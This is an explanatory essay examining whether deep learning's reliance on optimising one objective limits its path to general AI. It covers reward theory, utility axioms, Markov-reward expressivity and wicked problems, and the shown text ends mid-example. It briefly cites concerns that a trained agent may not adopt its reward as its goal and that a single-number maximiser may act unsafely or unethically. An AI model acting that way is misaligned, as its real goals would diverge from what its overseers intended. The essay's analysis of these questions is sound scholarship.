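# Whether deep learning has reached the limits of optimisation, and what that means for general AI

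## The claim, the argument behind it and the terms it uses

Almost all of today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use deep learning. Deep learning trains a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to improve a single number computed from data. This makes training an optimisation problem, which is a search for the choice that makes a given number as large or as small as possible.

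Some critics think this limits what deep learning can achieve. Most of them use "general AI" to mean a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, which includes questions such as what a poem means, which of two conflicting duties should take priority, or what is wrong with a failing school. Nobody has a formula for scoring answers to these questions. These critics argue that if deep learning can only raise or lower a score, it will stall before reaching general AI, and some believe it has already begun to stall.

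Herbert Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) and Alfredo Ibias's *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (2025) defend strong forms of the claim. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht have made related claims, and Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) argued that deep learning needs other techniques alongside it. Others reject the claim or part of it, including Richard Sutton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to VentureBeat, Sutton describes learning from rewards as "the first computational theory of intelligence". Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) attributes most of the intelligence of modern AI to one simple kind of optimisation.

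### Options, constraints and an objective

An optimisation problem has a set of options, usually some constraints that rule part of the set out, and an objective, which is a rule that gives each option a number. The solution is the allowed option with the best number. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, compress this into a line: optimisation is the process of choosing an x from a set M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f is the objective. They require f to order the whole set, so that any two options have a definite place relative to each other. Textbooks often write the problem as a minimisation:

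minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

The g's and h's are the constraints. Minimising f is the same as maximising −f, so either direction can be used. Machine-learning researchers call an objective a "loss" when they minimise it and a "reward" when they maximise it in reinforcement learning, a training method discussed below.

A classic example is finding the cheapest adequate diet. The options are all the baskets of food a person could buy, the constraints are minimum amounts of each nutrient, and the objective is the price. In the BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht recalls that the answer was flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk. "You wouldn't call that a diet," he adds. The answer was mathematically correct, but taste and variety didn't affect it because they weren't part of the objective. They could be added as further constraints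 or as penalties on top of the price, but then somebody has to decide how much to add to the price for a dull dinner.

The price of a nutritionally sufficient basket is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the eater wants. In *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho (2026) complains that people in his field often construct a wrong proxy and then declare it the perfect objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) similarly argue that reducing a real situation in business or public policy to decisions, objectives and constraints involves value judgements.

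Carissimo and Korecki point to two possible problems besides the choice of objective. The set of options may be a poor model of the world, and acting on the answer may change the world. If a whole country switched to the cheapest diet, the price of navy beans would rise and the diet would no longer be the cheapest.

### How deep learning uses an objective

In deep learning, the options are settings of the network's parameters. Engineers fix the network's structure beforehand. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) writes the network as a function f_θ, where θ stands for all the parameters. Training searches for a θ that makes an error function, the loss, small on a set of examples. The loss is usually an average over those examples. Ibias notes that there are normally no constraints, which leaves only the loss to minimise.

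A language model's training examples come from text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The right answer is the word that actually follows in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The loss on that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

Suppose the passage is "The ship sailed into the" and the next word is "harbour". A model that gives "harbour" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.386. If an update to the parameters raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to −ln 0.5 = 0.693. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. At 0.01 it would be 4.605, so the loss is high when a model gives very little probability to the word that comes next.

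Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a short way against its slope and repeats the calculation on fresh text. Each update changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η sets the length of the step.

A toy model with a vocabulary of four words, "harbour", "bay", "storm" and "fog", illustrates the arithmetic. Its only parameters are a score for each word. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With all four scores at zero, every word has a probability of 0.25. If the correct word is "harbour", the slope of the loss is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for its score and +0.25 for each of the others. With a step size of 1.1, the score of "harbour" rises to 0.825 and the rest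 fall to −0.275. The new probability of "harbour" is 2.28 / (2.28 + 3 × 0.76), which is 0.5, and the loss falls from 1.386 to 0.693. In a real model, billions of parameters determine the scores, the steps are far smaller, and each step is a compromise among many passages.

Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. A loss of 1.386 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words, and a loss of 0.693 to a perplexity of 2. Uncertainty in the text itself sets a lower limit on both figures. If the passage about the ship continues with "harbour" half the time and "bay" the other half, no model given only that passage can average a loss below 0.693 on the next word.

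### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

A model trained only in this way continues text plausibly, which is different from answering a question well. Developers therefore train it further with other objectives, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely.

When a model is trained on human preferences, people look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and that score becomes the reward for training the first model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the statistical difficulty as estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences. Because nobody writes down what a good answer is, the objective itself comes from an earlier optimisation, in which the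 reward model learned to match people's choices.

Training on checkable answers replaces the human judges with a program, which compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns a 1 or a 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this is appealing because, for many tasks, it is hard to demonstrate how to reach a solution but easy to check whether an attempt succeeded. The model can find its own methods, including ones that no human teacher would have shown it. However, on a hard problem nearly every attempt may score 0, which leaves the model very little to learn from.

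A checkable task is one whose answers a program or a proof-checker can mark quickly and reliably. An open-ended task has no answer key, and what counts as a good answer is partly unsettled. Most tasks people give each other fall in between. For example, anyone can look up the citations in a legal brief, but lawyers will dispute its argument.

### The argument in four steps

Hardly any critic states the case in exactly these words, but most versions of it fit the following form:

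1. Deep learning can master a problem only if the problem can take the form of optimising an objective over data.
2. Some problems that a general intelligence must handle cannot take that form.
3. Among the problems that can, deep learning has already made most of the gains it is going to make.
4. So deep learning will not reach general AI.

The history of the field gives some support to the suspicion behind the first two premises. Geffner recounts that AI research reached an impasse in the 1980s and then moved from writing programs for ill-defined problems to developing algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Deep learning came out of that shift. A critic can fairly ask whether the field solved the ill-defined problems or stopped working on them.

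On a strict definition of general AI, (4) follows from the first two premises without the third. Roitblat uses such a definition, under which a general intelligence must cover the full range of human problem solving, so a method fails if even one kind of problem is permanently out of its reach. On a looser definition, under which a system only has to match people at most paid work, the first two premises could be true and (4) still false, because the unreachable problems might be few or matter little for that work.

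The third premise, that progress is running out, supports the same conclusion by a separate argument. Someone can accept it and still think that every problem can be posed as an optimisation. This argument also assumes that present systems are not yet general, and it depends on the record of progress, which has no bearing on the first two premises.

### The training objective and the task

Premise 1 is ambiguous, and much of the argument depends on that ambiguity. Suppose somebody asks a language model for a speech for her sister's wedding. The model was trained to predict the next word, to score well with a reward model, and to produce correct mathematics and code. Nobody ever wrote down the objective "write a good speech for this couple".

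Premise 1 can be read in two ways. It could mean that deep learning always trains a model on some objective, which is true by definition and does not restrict the tasks the finished model can do. Or it could mean that a model can master only tasks that have an objective of their own. The argument depends on the second reading, because premise 2 is about tasks. That reading is a substantial claim about how far a model's competence extends beyond what it trained on. To derive it from the first, a critic has to show that training on an objective yields competence at that objective and little beyond it.

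François Chollet makes that case in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that neural networks learn a "far narrower task than the one we wanted to teach them", which is to map training inputs to training targets, and that they break when a case departs from the training data. He cites poor results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that he designed so that each would follow a rule the solver had not met before. Base language models rose only from 0% to about 10% on the original version while their scale grew roughly 50,000-fold. But Chollet reports in the same chapter that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with more computing power. He considers this the first sign of real adaptability in an AI model and attributes it to the work the model does when answering. For premise 1, this shows that it is risky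 to infer what a family of methods can do from one way of using it. Chollet's remaining objections to o3, its cost and its failures on a harder version of the test, concern efficiency and reliability, and neither depends on whether the puzzles have an objective.

There is also a gap between the objective and the trained model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, however well its designers specified it. A network of finite size can only approximate the ideal function, and training on limited computing power stops before it finds the best available parameters. An image classifier will misclassify some images even when "classify images correctly" is exactly what everyone wanted. A failure at some task may therefore mean that the objective was wrong, or that it was right and training fell short of it, and an observer can't tell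 which from the failure alone.

### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that deep learning is reaching the limits of optimisation can mean three things. An expressibility limit would mean that, for some problems, no objective captures what a good answer is. A specification limit would mean that a suitable objective may exist, but nobody can write it down or measure it well enough to train on. A performance limit would mean that present methods have stopped improving on some class of problems, or will stop, whatever the reason. Premise 2 is about expressibility limits, or in milder versions specification limits, and Premise 3 is about performance limits.

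The evidence for a performance limit is a record of results over time, and the latest such record counts against one. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity (the average loss) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Raschka (2026) takes the release as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For next-word prediction at one leading company, premise 3 looks false. The figures have no bearing on premise 2, however, because a model could get better at predicting code every year even if there were no objective for the meaning of a poem.

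A flat curve would not have established premise 2 either, because a method can stall with one reward signal and improve with another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a small-scale example, in which language models were trained by reinforcement learning and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference system. Models trained against an answer-checker did poorly, scoring 29.9 after training on mathematics problems and 35.1 after training on questions from many subjects. More data did not help, since a model trained with the same checker on 46 times as many of the many-subject questions scored 30.3. When a reward model replaced the checker, the score after training on the many-subject questions rose to 47.8, while every mathematics score stayed within 1.5 points of its earlier value. A model trained entirely on chat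 requests reached 61.2. Someone who had seen only the results from the checker might well have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

The limit in that experiment came from the objective. The checker rewarded only a correct final answer, so no number of checked answers could teach the other qualities of a good reply. The result is also weaker evidence against a specification limit than it may look. The reward model is a proxy and the judge in the test is another model, so a higher score shows that the answers moved closer to what such judges rate highly. It does not show whether people who know the subject would agree.

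The natural evidence for a specification limit is a record of failed attempts to write the objective down. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give the example of morality, where people have tried for a very long time without producing a simple set of rules, or a measurable reward, that captures good behaviour. Even where a measure exists, it may leave out most of what matters. *Deep Learning with Python* describes the $1 million prize that Netflix offered for the most accurate prediction of viewers' film ratings. The prize rewarded accuracy but took no account of running costs, and Netflix never used the winning system because it was too complex and needed too much computing.

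But LaCroix and Bengio leave open the possibility that deep learning could learn morality. They suggest that moral judgement may be like translation, which people can do well without being able to write down complete rules for it. When Google Translate relied on older statistical methods, a sentence from Hemingway translated into Japanese and back ended "there is no that nobody explained". After the switch to deep learning, it came back as "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". The network had learned from examples what people knew but could not spell out. This is an analogy, and its weakness is that translators agree about good translations far more often than people agree about right conduct. Even so, it shows that being unable to write an objective down does not mean that no objective exists.

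An expressibility limit is therefore the hardest of the three to establish. It requires an argument from the nature of the problem, for instance that the possible answers have no single order from worse to better, or that the problem has no fixed form until somebody has partly solved it. Low scores and a history of bad proxies are not enough, because we would expect both if a good objective existed but nobody had found it yet. A successful argument would also establish a specification limit, since nobody can write down an objective that does not exist, but not a performance limit, because a model might keep getting better at the task by training on something else.

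An expressibility limit hardly arises in one body of theory, because every task in it has an objective from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, defined over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Each environment comes with a reward function, which assigns a single number to what the agent does and what happens next, and general intelligence consists in collecting as much of that reward as possible. Roitblat objects to definitions of this kind because they take the objective as given, and he asks where the specification of the quantity to be maximised comes from.

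## Whether every task can be written as the maximisation of one number

If somebody can already describe a behaviour in full, it is easy to find a reward function that makes it optimal. The behaviour can be written as a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every situation (or "state") an agent might be in. If the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise, it collects the largest possible total by always following the policy. This works for a chess champion's moves, and for a great poem if each word counts as an action.

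But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and anyone who knew that would not need to train an agent to find it. So the trick does not answer Roitblat's question about where the objective comes from. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" if a task is just a fixed policy of this kind. They add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The matching reward ranks them badly because it takes one point off the poem for a wrong word, whether the word is a harmless synonym or ruins the last line.

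A better test of expressibility is whether one number can represent a full ranking of the ways to do a task, from best to worst.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list this reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped their field. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

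David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence, and abilities such as perception, language and social skill, serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for staying alive would have to learn to recognise food, remember where it had buried some and avoid hawks. In an interview on AIhub, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to summarise the proposal as the view that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent.

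The reward hypothesis contradicts premise 2 of the critics' argument, because it implies that every goal has an objective. *Reward is enough* contradicts the strong reading of premise 1, because the squirrel acquires a memory without any objective for remembering.

Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis of *Reward is enough* is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising one number could produce learning, imitation and some use of language, but doubt that it is enough for the rest. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company over different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.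 Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting limits which compromises an agent can find, and that strictly prioritising one aim over another cannot be expressed as a single number. They also think that an agent built to maximise one number would be more likely to behave unsafely or unethically, however intelligent it was.

### When a ranking can become a number

If someone can rank a finite set of options, with ties allowed, then an objective always exists. The worst option gets the number 1, the next worst gets 2, and so on. This requires only that any two options can be compared and that the preferences never run in a circle.

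Numbers of this kind give the order and nothing else, so they are little help when results are uncertain. They cannot show whether a certain second-best is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in the 1940s by ranking lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, their four axioms are:

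- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, in which case the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any probability p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.

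Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns each outcome a number such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Suppose someone likes the apple best and the chocolate least. We can set u(apple) = 1 and u(chocolate) = 0. If she is indifferent between the banana and a 70% chance of the apple (with the chocolate otherwise), then u(banana) = 0.7. We can use these values to predict her choice between gambles she has never considered. An even chance of the banana or the chocolate is worth 0.35, so she should prefer a 40% chance of the apple (again with the chocolate otherwise), which is worth 0.4.

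The numbers come entirely from preferences she already had. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking it helps to represent. The theorem therefore cannot help someone who does not know how to rank the options. It is also of little use for predicting what goals a trained system will have. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions that differ from its training.

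People also have sensible goals that break the axioms. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a "safety first" rule, under which any chance of a disaster, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. No break-even probability exists, so Continuity fails. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented numerically, but by a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to decisions made over time and show that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with an ordinary reward.

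A limit on risk can make preferences violate Independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a fixed formula can combine many drives, but that the limits survival imposes are harder to include. The paper's example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk of death. Route A yields 10 units of food at 4% risk and route B yields 20 units at 8%, so the animal should prefer A. Now suppose that, for either route, the animal has an even chance of taking it or staying at home, where it gets no food and faces no risk. The gamble on A yields 5 units on average at 2% risk, and the gamble on B yields 10 units at 4%. Both are within the limit, so the animal should now prefer the gamble on B. Maximising the expected value of a utility function cannot produce this switch.

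These cases count against the reward hypothesis but not against optimisation. "Gather as much food as possible at no more than 5% risk" is an objective with a constraint, which is the standard form of an optimisation problem.

### From a whole history to a single step

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can give a number, u, to a whole history, meaning everything an agent observes and does from start to finish, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues show that u can always be converted into such rewards by making each one the change in u that its step causes. If an essay is worth 2 after its first paragraph, 5 after its second and 4 after its third, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final 4.

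*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a complete text into one term for each step of writing it. The proof assumes that the model's internal representation distinguishes every stage of the text. A language model is well suited to this kind of reward because it has the text so far when it chooses each word.

In general, though, the reward for a step then depends on everything before it, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The standard theory uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives an example that does not fit, in which a robot should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only what is happening now, a wanted delivery and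 an unwanted one look identical and must earn the same reward.

Bowling and colleagues found exactly what preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to exist. Write t·h for a history that begins with step t and continues with h. A Markov reward r, with a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, gives the history the value

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

For two possible continuations A and B, the reward r(t) cancels out:

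u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

So an opening step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can never reverse which of them is better. The coffee task needs such a reversal, because bringing coffee is better than staying put after a request but worse without one.

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, states this condition without mentioning utilities. It requires indifference between two lotteries:

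[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

When γ(t) is 1, the chances are even, so an agent certain to go through step t does not mind which of the two histories the step delays. Preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and this result also has a computer-checked proof. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had reached a closely related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future.

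### A small task with no per-step reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. They defined tasks as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and proved that each kind includes some tasks with no such reward. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

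A version with two rooms shows why. An agent spends ten steps alternating between the rooms, so it is in each of them five times whatever it does. At every step it presses a left or a right button, and the task is to use the same button in both rooms. Call the policies LL, RR, LR and RL, with the button for the first room written first. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and b(L) and b(R) the rewards in the second. The totals are:

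V(LL) = 5a(L) + 5b(L)
V(RR) = 5a(R) + 5b(R)
V(LR) = 5a(L) + 5b(R)
V(RL) = 5a(R) + 5b(L)

Adding them in pairs gives V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL), because each side contains all four rewards five times. If LL and RR were both better than LR and RL, the left side would be larger, so no choice of rewards can produce that ranking. Discounting or unequal visits would change the weights, but the two sides would still be equal as long as the agent's actions did not affect which room it was in.

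Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that builds a suitable reward for a given finite environment or reports that none exists.

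Adding memory makes it possible to express the two-room task with a reward. If the state includes the last button pressed as well as the room, the reward can be 1 for pressing the same button again. LL and RR then score 9 each, because the first press has nothing to match, and LR and RL score 0. Similarly, a robot that remembers whether an order is outstanding can be given an ordinary reward for delivering coffee.

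Another fix is to use more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. In the two-room task, one reward could be +1 for pressing left in the first room and −1 for pressing left in the second, and the other could have the signs reversed. If both totals must be at least zero, LL and RR pass because both of their totals are zero, while LR and RL fail because each gets −5 on one of the rewards.

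However, the number of possible histories grows quickly. Ten presses of two buttons allow 1,024 histories and fifty allow more than 10¹⁵, so an agent cannot simply treat each one as a separate state, and usually it does not have to. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory for a broad class of preferences over a fixed number of steps. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for what to do next, and stay equivalent after any further step. For the two buttons, the agent only needs to remember the last press. Gaon and Brafman combined reinforcement learning with methods that learn such a memory from experience, and proved that some of the combinations eventually reach an optimal policy.

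*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) identifies a more practical drawback. If the memory contains the rewards collected so far, the agent still needs that information after training. A learned model of the rewards could supply it, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on that model's accuracy.

### Risk, compromise and keeping options open

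Skalse and Abate looked at three broad classes of task and found that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in each class.

One class involves caution about risk. A person might reasonably prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a curved utility function, such as a logarithm, in which each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard curves across all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected.

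Bowling and colleagues describe a case where this matters. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its designer scores each policy by its average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores higher if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent must remember the first number to follow this policy. If the state includes that number, an ordinary reward can make the policy optimal.

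Vamplew and colleagues had tasks with competing objectives in mind, and Skalse and Abate's theorem largely supports them. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose a taxi company has three possible routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. A manager who judges each route by its worse score will choose the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the first two routes score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5, while the third route scores 4.

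Yet the manager is still maximising one number for each route, the smaller of its two scores. Skalse and Abate suggest that gradient methods could train an agent directly on a formula for combining the totals if the formula is smooth enough to have a slope, and they give a softened version of the worse-score rule as an example. Silver and his co-authors were wrong to treat weighted sums as general enough, but the failure of weighted sums does not mean these tasks cannot be optimised.

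The remaining class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. "Always be able to return to the start" is an example, since an agent can obey it without ever going back. In any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying among them. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Abel and colleagues found the same difficulty with some simpler tasks, where each of several environments has a suitable reward but no single reward works in all of them. This is a serious problem for general AI, which will have to act in places its designers have not mapped. The problem does not affect an objective that can refer to the layout of the environment, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms that handle some modal tasks.

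### Where an expressibility limit could still come from

The reward hypothesis is false if it means that every goal can be expressed as a Markov reward, and Bowling and colleagues have established exactly when it holds. Abel and Ho list eleven ways of writing down goals and classify eight as more expressive than a Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and small programs that compute a reward. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping the reward function. It argues that known methods for breaking a reward problem into parts cannot cope with a game as large as Zelda, and that maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. Much of this case is about finding solutions, and a problem can be too hard to solve even when it has a good objective.

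Each counterexample begins with an exact statement of which behaviour is acceptable or better, and that statement can serve as the objective. In the two-room task, a designer could score the run at the end, giving 1 if the agent used the same button throughout and 0 if it did not. The theorems rule out splitting that score into rewards for single steps when the agent has no memory. This restriction mostly doesn't affect language models, because developers can score a finished answer as a whole, often with a reward model.

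The theorems narrow down where an expressibility limit could be. A language model's answers have a maximum length and use a finite vocabulary, so the number of possible answers to a question is finite, though enormous. If there is a complete and consistent ranking of those answers, the question has an objective, even if the question is what a poem means. A critic who thinks that no objective exists must therefore deny either Completeness or that the problem is definite enough to have a ranking at all. The theorems cannot exclude either possibility, because they assume a fixed set of options and preferences over it. They also don't provide a way to discover the ranking, so a specification limit could remain even for questions that have an objective.

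## Problems that must be framed before they can be optimised

People with a practical problem often have neither a fixed set of options nor settled preferences over them. Someone who takes over a failing school might blame poor teaching, hungry pupils, a bad bus route or a misleading exam, and each diagnosis suggests different things to change and a different measure of success. Many critics of optimisation think choosing the diagnosis is the hard part, and optimisation can only help once somebody has done it.

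### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, gave the classic version of this argument in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty or street crime. Three of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems bear directly on optimisation.

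A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Suppose a planner decides that poverty means low income and then asks why incomes are low. The cause might be a weak regional economy, which calls for investment, or a lack of skills, which makes the schools part of the problem. Because each explanation suggests a remedy, she can't finish describing the problem before she starts looking for solutions. Rittel and Webber concluded that defining the possible solutions and the measure of performance is the wicked part, and probably matters more than the subsequent search for an optimum.

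Planning problems also have no stopping rule. A planner can always try to do better, and stops because time, money or patience has run out. A chess player, by contrast, knows when she has found checkmate, and an optimiser can stop when no allowed option scores better.

Finally, answers to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false. An objective only has to rank answers, so this alone doesn't rule one out. But choosing an objective is difficult because people with different interests rank the same plans differently, and there is no agreed test of who is right.

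Rittel and Webber argued from examples and did not try to prove that no objective could exist. Some of the other properties they listed for wicked problems are obstacles to training more than to stating an objective. For example, they pointed out that every attempt at a solution has lasting consequences, so a city can't build a motorway just to see how it works. This is an obstacle for reinforcement learning because it usually needs a great many attempts.

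### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same year. He argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI would not need a new kind of method for ill-structured ones.

By Simon's criteria, a well-structured problem has a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. The solver can represent every state it might need to consider and every possible move, and can predict each move's effects accurately, all with a practicable amount of computation. Even chess fails this standard. The best move exists in principle, but nobody can compute it in most positions, so a program maximises an approximate score and has to replan when its opponent makes an unexpected move. Simon thought it only a slight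 exaggeration to say that every problem is ill structured until somebody prepares it for a solver.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few needs and a budget. There is no test for a good house, and the possible materials include marble, camel hide and ice. But the architect recalls that a house needs a structure, that the structure must hold utilities, and that these include heating. Thinking about heating brings up further facts, such as an indoor temperature of 70°F, a coldest expected night of −5°F and the rate at which the walls lose heat. The architect now has a small problem with clear requirements, and can solve it before moving on to the next. The problem being worked on at any moment is fairly well structured, although the design of the whole house never is.

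Simon proposed that a machine could work in the same way if it combined a problem solver with a large memory that kept interrupting it with new requirements. He compared this to battleship design, in which admirals stated the speed and armour they wanted and about fourteen naval departments then added their own requirements. The process has weaknesses, since a later decision can undo an earlier one and a requirement that nobody remembers has no effect on the design.

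Simon also answered the claim that the real work in problem solving is structuring the problem. He wrote that if this were so, a person given several similar problems would find only the first one difficult. But he accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring, and only a fraction into solving the problem once it is structured.

Simon did not think the architect was optimising the house as a whole. In Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial* in which Simon advises designers of cities, buildings and economies to give up optimising a utility function, and to consider whether different styles might be desirable variants rather than better or worse alternatives. Simon therefore agreed with Rittel and Webber that large design problems have no single objective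 at the outset, but he thought machines could handle them anyway. If he was right, a model trained on some other objective might still learn to work as the architect does, even if the second premise of the critics' argument is true of house design.

### The cheapest adequate diet

Benjamin Recht's *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026, argues that optimisation works extremely well on some problems and badly on many others to which people apply it. The minimum-cost diet is one of its early examples. The economist George Stigler posed the problem in 1945 with 77 foods and nine nutrients:

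minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i from 1 to 9, with every xⱼ ≥ 0

Here xⱼ is the quantity of food j, cⱼ is its price, aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient i in one unit of that food, and bᵢ is the minimum amount of nutrient i the body needs each day. These minimums included 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein.

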